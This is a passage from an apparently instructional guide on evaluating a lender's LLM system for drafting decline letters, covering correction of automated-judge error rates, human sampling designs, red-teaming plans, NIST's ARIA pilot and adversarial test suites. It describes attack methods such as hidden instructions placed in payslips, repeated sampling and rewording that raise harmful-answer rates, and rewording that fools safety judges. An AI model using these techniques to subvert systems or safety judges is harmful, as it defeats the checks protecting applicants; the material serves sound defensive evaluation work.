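In practice the lender has to estimate *s* and *f*. Suppose it plants errors in 50 letters and the judge flags 40. Reviewers confirm that 300 other letters are correct, and the judge flags nine. The 95% confidence interval for *s* runs from about 69% to 91%, and across that range the corrected error rate falls only from 2.3% to 1.7%. The interval for *f* runs from about 1.4% to 5.6%. If *f* is 1.4%, the corrected error rate is 4%, and if *f* is above 4.54%, the corrected rate is negative, which is impossible.

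The false-flag rate matters so much because there are 49 good letters for every bad one. The approximate variance of the corrected rate shows the same thing:

[Var(*p*) + (1 − θ)² Var(*f*) + θ² Var(*s*)] / (*s* − *f*)².

With θ at 2%, uncertainty about *f* gets a weight of 0.96 and uncertainty about *s* a weight of 0.0004. The standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.81 for reviewing 300 random letters without a judge. The correction removes the judge's bias, but here it wastes much of the human review.

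*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to narrow it by choosing how many good and bad outputs to include in the human-checked examples. For the lender, the best division would be about 21 good letters for every bad one.

Simulation can also carry uncertainty about the judge's accuracy into the corrected rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to estimate how often items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. In a check against known answers, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then drew new values for both success rates at random, resampled the papers and recalculated the corrected rate, repeating the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results formed the confidence interval.

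Sometimes the correction fails completely. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for a film catalogue fell below zero because the false-flag rate was estimated from three examples. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged nothing in a batch in which people confirmed 23 defects. In that case, the formula can only give zero or less. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result is also unstable when *s* − *f* is small, meaning the judge flags bad letters hardly more often than good ones.

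The correction also assumes that *s* and *f* stay the same. If the lender replaces the model that drafts the letters, the new model may make subtler errors that the judge misses more often. The lender would then have to estimate both figures again.

### The two-stage design

Kim proposes keeping human ratings in the final estimate. The judge first rates every output. People then rate a random sample of the outputs, and their ratings correct the judge's total.

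For the lender, the judge flags 4.54% of the 40,000 letters. Reviewers then read a random 300 without seeing its verdicts. Suppose the judge had flagged 14 of those letters (4.67%) and the reviewers fail six (2%). The judge overstated the error rate in the sample by 2.67 points, so the lender subtracts that from the total:

4.54% + (2.00% − 4.67%) = 1.87%.

On average, this gives the rate the reviewers would have found by reading every letter, even if the judge is poor, because the lender estimates the judge's average error from the random sample. Kim uses a version of this method called a doubly robust estimator. When ratings are missing, it stays valid if the analyst correctly models either the missing ratings or the chance that each rating is missing. The lender drew the sample itself, so it knows that chance exactly.

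### How many human ratings the judge can replace

The saving depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings can predict. Suppose the judge rates *N* outputs and people rate *n* of them. If human ratings have variance σ², the judge predicts a part with variance R²σ² and leaves a remainder with variance (1 − R²)σ². The lender can average the predicted part over all *N* outputs but the remainder only over the *n* that people rated, so the variance of the estimate is

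R²σ²/*N* + (1 − R²)σ²/*n*.

A plain average of *n*\* human ratings has variance σ²/*n*\*. Setting the two equal and cancelling σ² gives Kim's sample-size relation in a simpler form:

1/*n*\* = R²/*N* + (1 − R²)/*n*, so *n* = (1 − R²) / (1/*n*\* − R²/*N*).

In Kim's example, an evaluator wants an estimate as precise as 200 human ratings would give, and R² is 0.7. With 2,000 automated ratings, the evaluator needs 65 human ratings (0.3 / (0.005 − 0.00035) = 64.5, rounded up). With 400 automated ratings, 100 human ratings are enough. The evaluator always needs at least *n*\*(1 − R²) = 60 human ratings, however many outputs the judge rates, because the automated ratings don't explain the other 30% of the variance in human ratings.

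Kim also shows how to divide human ratings when the judge is better at some kinds of output than others. Suppose there are 500 outputs of each of two kinds, and R² is 0.8 for the first kind and 0.3 for the second. With the judge, the evaluator can match the precision of 200 human ratings alone by using 94, with 33 from the first kind and 61 from the second. Choosing 150 and 45 would give the same precision but take more than twice as many ratings. However, the best division usually saves little compared with sampling both kinds at the same rate. In Kim's comparisons, the saving reached 12.9% when the R² values were 0.8 and 0.1, but was just over 2% when they were 0.6 and 0.3.

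The evaluator has to estimate R² from a pilot, and a small pilot can easily overstate it. If the evaluator in the first example plans for 0.7 and the true value is 0.5, the 65 human ratings combined with the judge give only as much precision as about 126 human ratings alone. Kim advises planning with a cautiously low value. The method also treats human ratings as correct, so it can't detect errors that reviewers miss.

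An R² of 0.7 would be optimistic for the lender. If 2% of letters are bad, a judge that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 3% of good letters has an R² of about 0.27, because 65% of its flags are false alarms. With this judge, the lender would need about 220 human reviews to match the precision of 300 without it, saving roughly 13 hours. If half the letters were bad, the same judge would have an R² of about 0.61.

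### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians have developed a broader family of methods on the same principle. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes prediction-powered inference (PPI) as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one to improve precision. The simple correction above, from 4.54% to 1.87%, is a basic example. A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight λ:

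estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all letters − judge's rate in the sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives the simple correction, and setting λ = 0 leaves the judge out. The best λ for the lender's judge is about 0.35. Using λ = 1 would be worse than leaving the judge out, because the judge's many false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove.

The judge can also guide which letters people read. The lender could treat flagged and unflagged letters as separate strata. The table compares these approaches, each with 300 human reviews.

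| How the lender uses the judge | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.81 points |
| Corrects the judge's rate at full weight | 1.04 points |
| Corrects it at the best weight | 0.69 points |
| Reviews flagged and unflagged letters in proportion (14 and 286) | 0.68 points |
| Reviews flagged letters more heavily (78 and 222) | 0.48 points |

Proportional sampling does about as well as PPI++ and needs no fitted weight. Sampling flagged letters more heavily does much better, and would be about as precise as 850 random reviews. But it relies on the judge missing few errors. The 222 unflagged letters in the sample would contain about one error on average. Each of them represents 172 letters, so one more error would raise the estimated rate by 0.43 percentage points.

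### Sampling within score bands

With a yes/no judge, the lender can sort the letters into only two strata. If the judge instead gives the probability that a letter contains an error, the lender can use several. The probability is also useful in the correction. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) compared using three language models' probabilities with using only their most likely category, on three collections of social-science texts. When they used human labels to correct the models directly, keeping the probabilities reduced the error of their regression estimates by 3.40% to 20.80%. With a correction model trained on the human labels, the reduction was 0.57% to 4.08%. Without human correction, the probabilities did better in only five of nine comparisons.

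*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether correction still helps once evaluators have sampled by score. It used three datasets of human preferences between chatbot answers, and answers from 19 systems that had to support their claims with evidence. People had already rated every item, so the researchers could hide most of the ratings, estimate the average from the rest and measure the estimate's error.

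In the main comparisons, the researchers revealed a quarter of the human ratings, drawing from each of ten score bands in proportion to its size. On the preference data, sampling without the bands gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher. After banding, a linear correction based on the scores could reduce squared error by only a further 1.00% to 5.27%, even with the best fixed weights. The researchers could calculate those weights only because they had all the human ratings. The correction adds little because letters with similar scores are already in the same band.

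Unequal sampling had larger effects in both directions. The researchers used the automatic scores to predict which bands would have the most varied human ratings, and sampled those more heavily. Across the 19 answering systems, the change in squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the top band had scores close to 1, so the method cut its sample from 25 answers to five, but people found only 77% of the answers in that band supported by their evidence. The lender would run the same risk if it reviewed few of the letters its judge confidently passed and many of those letters were bad.

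A pilot can reveal such problems, but it makes the confidence interval harder to calculate. Liu and colleagues also spent part of the budget on a pilot, then set the remaining sample sizes halfway between those calculated from the pilot and those calculated from the scores alone. This reduced squared error for 17 of the 19 systems compared with using the scores alone. However, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88.09% to 93.54% of the time. When the remaining sample sizes were based on the pilot alone, the intervals contained it only 75.24% to 91.22% of the time.

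One cause was that pilot results influenced how many more ratings each band received, so pooling all the ratings could bias the average. The other was that standard errors calculated from small samples were often too low. In a version without the bias, the estimated variance was right on average, but its median was only 55% to 75% of the true value, so most intervals were too narrow.

For a team with automatic scores but no relevant human ratings from the past, Liu and colleagues recommend a simple start:

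1. Divide the outputs into five to ten bands by score, or fewer if the budget is small.
2. Before anyone rates an output, fix the number to draw from each band in proportion to its size.
3. Draw that number at random within each band.
4. Average the human ratings in each band and weight the averages by the bands' shares of all outputs.

The lender could sort its letters by the judge's score into ten bands of 4,000 and draw 30 from each. It would not need to reweight the results, and it could keep its acceptance rule of at most three errors in 300 letters. Proportional sampling makes the number of errors vary less from sample to sample, so a system with a true error rate of 3% is no more likely to pass than under simple random sampling. The judge affects only which letters people read, so if its scores are useless, the lender loses little more than the cost of running it.

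### Replacing reviewers altogether

Some researchers argue that an automated judge can replace human reviewers if it passes a formal test. Reviewers disagree with one another, so it would be unfair to require the judge to match them perfectly. Hiring another reviewer adds little if the judge represents the group as well as that reviewer would.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this argument into a procedure. At least three people and the judge rate the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the judge agree with the others. It calculates the share of items on which the judge matches or beats the person, and the share on which the person matches or beats the judge. The judge wins if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin. Calderon and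 colleagues set the margin at 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers to reflect the cost of human work. The judge passes if it wins against at least half the people, after a correction for running several tests.

The researchers tried six models on ten datasets. For nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompting, but success varied by criterion. For example, all the models that could read images of skin lesions passed on features related to colour but struggled with shape.

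The standard test is too easy to pass when failures are rare. Suppose three reviewers all fail the same two letters out of 100 and pass the rest. A judge that passes every letter would do worse than each reviewer on only those two letters, a difference of 0.02. This is well within the margin of 0.2, so the judge would pass the test without catching either failure. The lender would need the modified test that Calderon and colleagues offer for unbalanced ratings. They also suggest stricter thresholds where the stakes are high.

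*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that doesn't require the same people to rate every item. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether agreement stays almost as high. By default, disagreement may rise by no more than 10%. The test measures agreement with alpha, so it would reject the judge that passes every letter, whose verdicts would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.5.

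Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges passed the test in 35.3% of the combinations with a standard prompt, and in 47.3% when each used its best prompt. The second figure is probably slightly too high, because the best prompts were chosen on the same data. About 100 items were often enough for the test. It worked well on one dataset that also had known correct labels. Eight of the nine judge set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

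Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because in their simulations random ratings began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1. The confidence interval for the lender's alpha ran from −0.02 to 0.77, so the lender can't yet be sure its reviewers agree enough for the test to be meaningful.

A stronger objection to removing human reviewers from the estimate is that the judge's mistakes take much more work to correct. The test shows whether the judge is about as good as a typical reviewer, but the raw error rate a typical reviewer reports can be wrong too. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly fails 3% of good letters would also report 4.54% when the true rate is 2%. If people review 300 letters, a senior reviewer can correct this by rechecking the 14 or so that fail. With the judge, the lender would have to recheck 1,816 flagged letters,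 which would take about 300 hours and still miss the 160 bad letters the judge passed.

A pass also applies only to the judge and the letters as they were when tested. If the drafting model changes, a judge working alone may miss a new kind of error that fresh human ratings could reveal. Kim adds that a judge doesn't have to reach any threshold of agreement to be useful, since even a modest R² saves some human ratings.

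Kim accepts that automated judges may replace people where the stakes are low and the quality being rated is well defined. The lender could reasonably use a judge alone to compare draft prompts during development, because a bad choice only creates some extra work. Decline letters are legally required notices, so the error rate used to decide whether to deploy the system should still come from letters that people have read.

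## Red-teaming by people

Reviewers and automated judges can find only the failures that occur in the letters they read. A red team tries to provoke other failures, and its results are harder to interpret than those of a random sample. If the lender just asks a few colleagues to try to make the system fail, it won't know afterwards what they tried or what they would have counted as a failure.

### Setting up an exercise

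The lender should start with the harms it wants to prevent rather than a list of known tricks. An ordinary application that leads the letter-drafting system to invent a bankruptcy harms the applicant, while making the system write a poem harms no applicant, though it may take skill.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) covers the work of Microsoft's red team on more than 100 of the company's products and describes how the team plans its exercises. The team breaks each possible failure down into the system, the person involved, the techniques that person uses, the weakness they exploit and the resulting damage. The person can be an attacker or someone using the product normally.

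The team tests complete products because the weak point may lie outside the model. In one case it was an outdated video-processing component. For the lender, it might be the software that extracts text from applicants' payslips. The team also found that simple methods, such as carefully worded requests, often worked as well as techniques that need access to a model's internal calculations. The lender therefore doesn't need a team of only machine learning specialists.

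Different participants find different failures. Underwriters know which false reasons would sound plausible. Security testers know how outside text can reach the model. Customers fill in forms in ways that staff would not think of. People from groups that have faced discrimination in lending may notice wording that others would overlook. The testers should not include anyone who built the system, although its builders can explain how it works.

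The written instructions should define what counts as a failure and what is off limits, but leave the choice of method to the testers. The instructions should also set a time limit and a minimum number of attempts. Otherwise one tester may spend two hours on a single elaborate idea while another makes forty quick attempts, and the lender won't be able to compare their results.

Testers should log every attempt, including those that fail. Each entry should include the tester's name, the time, the system version, the complete input and output, and the tester's goal. Without a record of failed attempts, nobody can tell whether a part of the system with no successful attacks resisted them or was never tested.

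### A plan for the decline letters

The lender could fit its plan on one page:

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| System | A frozen copy of the whole system, including the document reader, retrieval step and filter, with made-up applicants only |
| Testers | Three underwriters, three security testers, three ordinary customers and three people from affected groups |
| Effort | Two hours and at least ten attempts per tester on each of the four harms, for a total of 96 hours and at least 480 attempts |
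| Invented reasons | Testers submit sparse, contradictory or unusual files. A finding is any ground for the decline that has no basis in the file. |
| Unequal treatment | Testers submit pairs of applications that differ only in a detail suggesting, for example, the applicant's sex, age or national origin. A finding is a repeated difference in the reasons, tone or advice. |
| Another applicant's data | Testers use similar names, shared addresses and joint applications. A finding is any detail from the wrong person's file. |
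| Hidden instructions | Testers place text addressed to the model in submitted documents, including where a human reader might not notice it. A finding is any effect of that text on the letter. |
| Severity | *Critical* for another person's data or a promise of credit, *serious* for a material error or unequal treatment, *minor* for anything else |
| Follow-up | The lender reproduces each finding, names someone to fix it and retests the fixed system |

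Two of these harms need special preparation. To test for disclosure, the lender can give each made-up applicant a unique detail, such as an employer that doesn't exist. If that employer appears in another applicant's letter, the leak is obvious and no real person's data has been exposed.

To test for unequal treatment, testers must generate several letters for each version, because two letters for the same application can differ. Suppose the reasons are vague in six of 20 letters for one version and two of 20 for the other. A gap at least that large would occur about 24% of the time if the system treated both versions alike, so the testers should generate more letters before recording a finding. They should also keep the decision record the same in both versions. This tests only the letters, so the lender needs a separate test of whether the scoring model discriminates.

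### Reproducing and fixing a finding

A single bad letter may be hard to reproduce, so the lender should run the same input several times and record how often the failure occurs. If it occurs in four of 20 runs, the engineers can estimate how many runs they need to test a fix. Five clean runs would be weak evidence that the fix worked, because a failure with a 20% rate would be absent from all five about a third of the time. It would be absent from 20 runs only about 1% of the time.

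The engineers should also vary the input. If hidden text in a payslip changes the letter, blocking that exact sentence can leave the weakness intact. The better repair may be outside the model. For example, the engineers could stop the system from disclosing another applicant's data by preventing the retrieval step from opening other applicants' files, which is safer than instructing the model not to mention them.

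The lender should rate the harm separately from how easily someone can cause it. An invented missed payment does the same harm whether an applicant triggers it by leaving a box blank or an expert triggers it on the fortieth attempt. The first case is more urgent, though, because it may already be happening to customers.

A repair can also cause new errors. A stricter filter for invented reasons might remove some true ones, so reviewers should read a fresh sample of ordinary letters from the repaired system. The lender can add the confirmed findings to a test suite to check later versions for the same faults.

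### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST compared red-teaming with two other kinds of testing in ARIA 0.1, a pilot evaluation of seven chatbot applications from five organisations. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues published the results in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* in November 2025.

The pilot used three everyday scenarios to represent more serious risks. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without revealing the plot, a task that represented protecting private or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, it had to respect dietary restrictions and other preferences, a task that represented risks from personalisation, such as harmful bias. In Pathfinder, it gave travel advice, which let NIST study confidently stated falsehoods. These scenarios are safe and easy to repeat, but success at withholding a plot twist is only indirect evidence that a system would protect a bank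 customer's data.

NIST tested each scenario at three levels. Model testing used short scripts, with just five prompts for Pathfinder. In red-teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary task, such as planning a trip. An application could break its rules by releasing prohibited content or by withholding permitted content. The lender should likewise check for both missing and invented reasons, since a system could avoid inventing reasons by explaining too little.

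NIST (2025) also gave red-teamers a questionnaire that the lender could adapt. The questions covered how many attacks they tried, how many succeeded, how much effort these took, whether failures were obvious, what strategy they used and whether they saw any harmful results outside the scenario. The last question is useful because, as NIST's Mark Przybocki explains in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, human testers can reveal effects that nobody knew about beforehand.

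Seven annotators then made 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues. Four of them assessed whether an application had broken its rules, which accounted for 964 of the annotations. The main question had two sets of results:

| Did the application violate a guardrail? | Non-calibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | – |
| No determination, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 | – |

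*The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) describes how the pilot's annotators were to calibrate their answers. They would regularly discuss difficult cases, then settle discrepancies by consensus in a formal review. If they couldn't agree, NIST would keep their separate answers instead of taking a majority vote. If the pilot followed this plan, the calibrated answers are those that annotators reached after discussion.

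Violations make up 29% of the yes and no answers before calibration and 18% after it. The calibrated set is much smaller and may cover a different mix of dialogues, so the drop does not show that discussion overturned a third of the violations. Neither figure estimates how often the applications fail in ordinary use, because the dialogues come from all three levels of testing.

NIST also combined annotations and testers' answers to score the validity and reliability risk of three applications from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk. The scores draw on 196 annotated sessions and the answers of 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025, *Branching Out*). An application's overall score is the highest of its scores at the three levels, so a good result at one level can't offset a bad one at another.

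| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Application A did much better on the script than with people. Annotators answered some questions, such as whether the dialogue was unnatural, only for sessions with people. But on the five questions they answered at every level, A still averaged 0.72 in scripted model testing, 3.04 in red-teaming and 2.13 in field testing, where lower is better. A lender that had run only the script could have missed problems that arose even in normal use.

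The order was reversed for application C. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators saw, that the application may handle single scripted prompts badly, or that the script may not resemble real meal planning. C's high scores in model testing also come from small samples. The results therefore don't show that red-teaming is generally the harshest test. NIST also warns against comparing the three applications, because each had a different task and the scores don't account for uncertainty.

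Field testers, who used the applications, also judged them differently from the annotators. Their answers gave A a lower risk score than the annotators did (1.67 against 3.06) and B a higher one (5.00 against 3.58). The lender should therefore collect testers' opinions, but have someone with the decision record check every letter the testers produce.

### What a count of findings can show

The number of faults a red team finds depends on its effort as well as on the system. Suppose a system has ten faults and each tester has a 20% chance of finding each fault. Three testers would find about five faults on average, and eight testers would find about eight. If the lender hired the larger team for its second exercise, the system could seem to have got worse even if it hadn't changed.

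The number of findings also depends on the testers' skill. An experienced security tester may find in ten minutes what others would miss in a week. Counts can also mislead because twenty bad letters may come from one fault in the retrieval step. The lender should group findings by cause and report how many attempts and hours they took. Even then, a lower count in a second round may only mean that the testers have run out of good ideas, so the lender should bring in some new testers.

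If the testers find nothing in 480 attempts, the lender can't apply the rule of three, because the testers didn't choose their inputs at random. They may also share the same blind spots. If only one in 20 people like them would think of a particular attack, there is a 54% chance that none of the 12 would, and giving them more time might not help. With 51 testers, as in the ARIA pilot, the chance would fall to about 7%.

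The lender can check how well the team finds weaknesses by planting a few in the test copy, much as it plants errors for reviewers. If the team misses most of them, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none.

Splitting the testers into two similar teams that work separately can also help estimate how many faults they missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and 6 of these are found by both. The second team found half of the first team's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, there are about 20 in total. The teams found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. This is probably an underestimate, because both teams tend to find the easy faults and miss the hard ones. The method also gives no estimate when neither team finds a fault.

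### The criticism that red-teaming reassures more than it tests

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues made a version of this criticism in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). They examined recent exercises and the research literature, and found it unclear what the term covers, what role red-teaming can play in regulation and how it relates to the older practice in cybersecurity. They accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but argue that presenting it as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning visible precautions that reassure people without protecting them much.

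The objection applies easily to the lender, which could truthfully tell an examiner that an independent red team had tested its letters even if three people had spent one afternoon on the task. The OCC's framework lists red-team testing as a possible form of evidence, so a lender also has a reason to hold an exercise just to be able to report one. Feffer and colleagues propose a set of questions to guide future exercises, which would make such a claim easier to check.

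Microsoft's red team acknowledges scepticism about red-teaming and offers its own experience as a partial answer. It distinguishes red-teaming from benchmark testing, stresses the need for human judgement and concedes that the work of securing a system is never complete. Its experience is good evidence that red-teaming exercises can find real faults, but it can't show how many they miss. The evidence also comes from a company testing its own products.

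*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) agrees with much of the criticism. It argues that exercises now focus too much on flaws in individual models and have lost red-teaming's original purpose of challenging an organisation's assumptions. On this view, the lender's red team should also be free to ask whether a model should write the complex letters at all.

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the public's part in evaluating these systems. The lender could act on this by asking people from affected groups to help choose which harms to test for before testing starts. If they only join the test sessions, they can look for unfair wording but can't object that the plan leaves out something more important to them.

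It is hard to satisfy all these critics with one exercise. Fixed scenarios and attempt counts make the work easier to check, but they can stop testers from following an unexpected lead. The lender could reserve the last few hours for open-ended testing and report those results separately. Schwartz and colleagues also point out that red-teaming can't give a complete picture of a system's risks on its own, because it is adversarial.

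The criticism is strongest when a company reports only that an exercise took place. The lender can answer much of it by giving examiners the plan, the log, the unresolved findings and the retest results. If it can't produce those records, it shouldn't cite the exercise as evidence that the letters are safe to send.

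## Adversarial test suites

Red-teaming finds faults in one version of a system. An adversarial test suite is a fixed set of inputs designed to provoke failures. The lender can rerun it whenever the model, prompt or filter changes.

### From findings to test cases

Suppose the red team hid text in a payslip and got the system to promise the applicant credit. The lender should store perhaps ten variants of this attack that differ in wording, position and type of document, so that engineers can't pass the test by blocking one sentence. It should also add a few harmless payslips with similar text, such as an employer's note on how to interpret a bonus, to check whether a fix has made the system reject ordinary documents.

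The suite should also cover hazards that the lender can foresee but nobody has found yet, such as an empty employment field, contradictory dates or joint applicants with different surnames. Each case needs a complete input, a pass condition, a severity and a number of runs.

A suite like this is an automated benchmark evaluation, and NIST published voluntary draft guidance on such evaluations in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, says they can't meet every objective but suggests they may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

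### Testing relations between letters

Some pass conditions are simple. For example, a letter about a declined application must never offer credit. Others are harder to write because many different letters would be acceptable. But the lender can often work out how two letters should relate to each other, and check that they do, without a reference answer for either. Software testers call this metamorphic testing.

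| Test | What the lender changes | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Only the applicant's name, everywhere in the file | Both letters give the same reasons in equally specific terms |
| Paraphrase | The wording of the underwriter's note and the applicant's explanations, but no facts | Both letters give the same reasons and the same figures |
| Missing fact | One fact, such as length of employment, which the lender deletes from the file | The letter neither states nor implies a value for it. If a principal reason depends on the fact, the system holds the letter for staff |
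| Changed ground | The main ground for the decline, with the rest of the file adjusted to match | The letter names the new ground and no longer mentions the old one |

A system that sent every applicant the same vague letter would pass the name and paraphrase tests. The changed-ground test would expose it.

Some evidence suggests that paraphrase tests are worth running. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on tests in which 14 models ran each task five times. AI agents often handled real technical faults well, such as a failed connection, but had trouble when someone worded the same instruction differently. The lender should have a person check its paraphrases, because rewording can change a fact, for example by turning "paid late twice" into "often paid late".

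Because letters vary from run to run, the lender also needs a baseline from pairs of letters it generates from identical files. Suppose the reasons differ in 15 of 500 pairs from identical files and in 30 of 500 pairs with different names. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so the name probably affects the letters.

Relation tests can't show that the reasons in the letters are true. If both letters cite the same made-up missed payment, the pair still passes. The lender still has to compare letters with the decision record, but it can use relation tests for qualities it can't check against the record, such as whether two applicants receive equally clear explanations.

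### Attack success rate and repeated tries

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that produce a failure, given a stated number of tries and method of judging. Suppose the lender runs 50 attack cases 20 times each, and 30 of the 1,000 letters fail. The success rate per try is 3%. If those 30 failures came from 15 different cases, 30% of the cases succeeded at least once. Either figure could be called "the attack success rate", so a report that doesn't specify which one it uses is ambiguous.

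If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that it works at least once in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A failure with a 0.5% chance per try has a 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39% chance of happening at least once in 100 tries. An ordinary applicant receives one letter, so the rate per try is the relevant figure for accidental failures. The 39% is more relevant to a fraudster who can submit 100 applications.

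The average success rate per try isn't enough to calculate what share of attack cases will work at least once over many tries. If each of 200 cases works 0.5% of the time, about 79 will work at least once when each is tried 100 times. If one case always works and the other 199 never do, the average is still 0.5%, but only one case will work.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how repeating 313 unmodified harmful requests affected the chance of getting a harmful answer from five fairly small models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next piece of text, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The corresponding figures for Phi-4 were 1.0% and 27.1%. A program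 could easily send the same request 10,000 times.

Sampling settings also affect the result. Chouldechova and colleagues tested two Llama 2 models with 100 harmful prompts, drawing 49 responses per prompt under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but a prompt with a small chance of success on each response is likely to succeed at least once if it is repeated enough times. The lender should therefore run its suite at the temperature it uses for real letters.

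The choice of prompts can matter even more. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording. A suite with only one wording of each attack could miss such a weakness.

Adversarial test results also depend on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) generated 9,000 responses per model from 90 prompts. The models' failure rates relative to one another changed when the definition also included gibberish or any answer that wasn't a refusal.

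### When two success rates can be compared

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, comparing two rates is meaningful if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate soundly measures its quantity (measurement validity).

They show how the first condition can fail with a published comparison of two attack methods, which had success rates of 89% and 31%. The researchers who made that comparison sampled 392 responses per prompt for the first method and used an automated scorer to pick the most promising one. For the second, they generated a single response from the final version of each attack. Even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the figures can't show which method is better.

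Repeating a plain prompt can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 plain prompts from another study and sampled 50 responses to each from a Llama 2 model at a high temperature. Of these prompts, 83% succeeded at least once. The original study reported an 88% success rate for its best attack. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap may not mean much, but the result suggests that any new attack should have to beat simple repetition.

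Those 160 prompts also have a measurement validity problem. They were supposed to request content that AI companies prohibit, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. They judged seven borderline and two harmless. Each answer to a harmless prompt raises a model's attack success rate, even though the model has done nothing wrong.

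It isn't always obvious which prompts are harmful. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, six models classified the same English requests about automated decisions and advice in regulated industries. One classified 13% of them as safe, and another 81%. The lender should have its compliance staff confirm that each attack case would cause a real failure if it worked.

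To compare two versions of its system, the lender should use the same cases, number of tries, temperature and judge for both. Even then, the judge may be more accurate on one version's letters than on the other's.

### Errors in judging attacks

If a judge recognises a share *s* of successful attacks and wrongly counts a share *f* of failed ones, the measured success rate averages

*s*α + *f*(1 − α),

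where α is the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from both. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has *s* = 76% and *f* = 16% for the first system, and *s* = 90% and *f* = 30% for the second. The overall accuracy is the same, but the judge makes more false alarms on the second system and misses fewer real successes.

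Judges also misclassify responses in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two kinds of judge often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful response, a mistake they rarely made with other models. In another study, the judge counted some responses with no real content as successful attacks until the researchers filtered them out.

The wording of an answer can affect the verdict too. In the study of inconsistent judges, a model rewrote each answer in ten ways, for example by making it more formal or moving the conclusion to the end. Each judge's safety verdicts usually matched across the versions, but after correcting for chance agreement, each judge was much less consistent about safety than about whether the answer was a refusal. The researchers warn that people could use such rewording to fool a judge.

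More tries also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly counts one harmless letter in 1,000 as a failure, about 10% of cases that produce only harmless letters will be counted as failures at least once in 100 tries. With 10,000 tries, as in Angell and colleagues' experiment, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would cause 63% of such cases to be counted as failures. The judge probably had a far lower false-alarm rate than that on answers from Olmo-3-7B, one of the models they tested, because it counted failures for only 17.9% of requests. Its error rate on the other models' answers may have been different.

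As with ordinary letters, a person should recheck every letter the judge flags as a failure and a random sample of those it passes. If the suite produces 6,000 letters and the judge flags 60, rechecking those 60 takes about ten hours.

### Failure rates in the suite and in use

A suite's failure rate, like a red team's findings, describes only inputs the lender chose because they were dangerous. If 12 of 200 attack cases succeed, that doesn't mean 6% of the 40,000 letters will fail.

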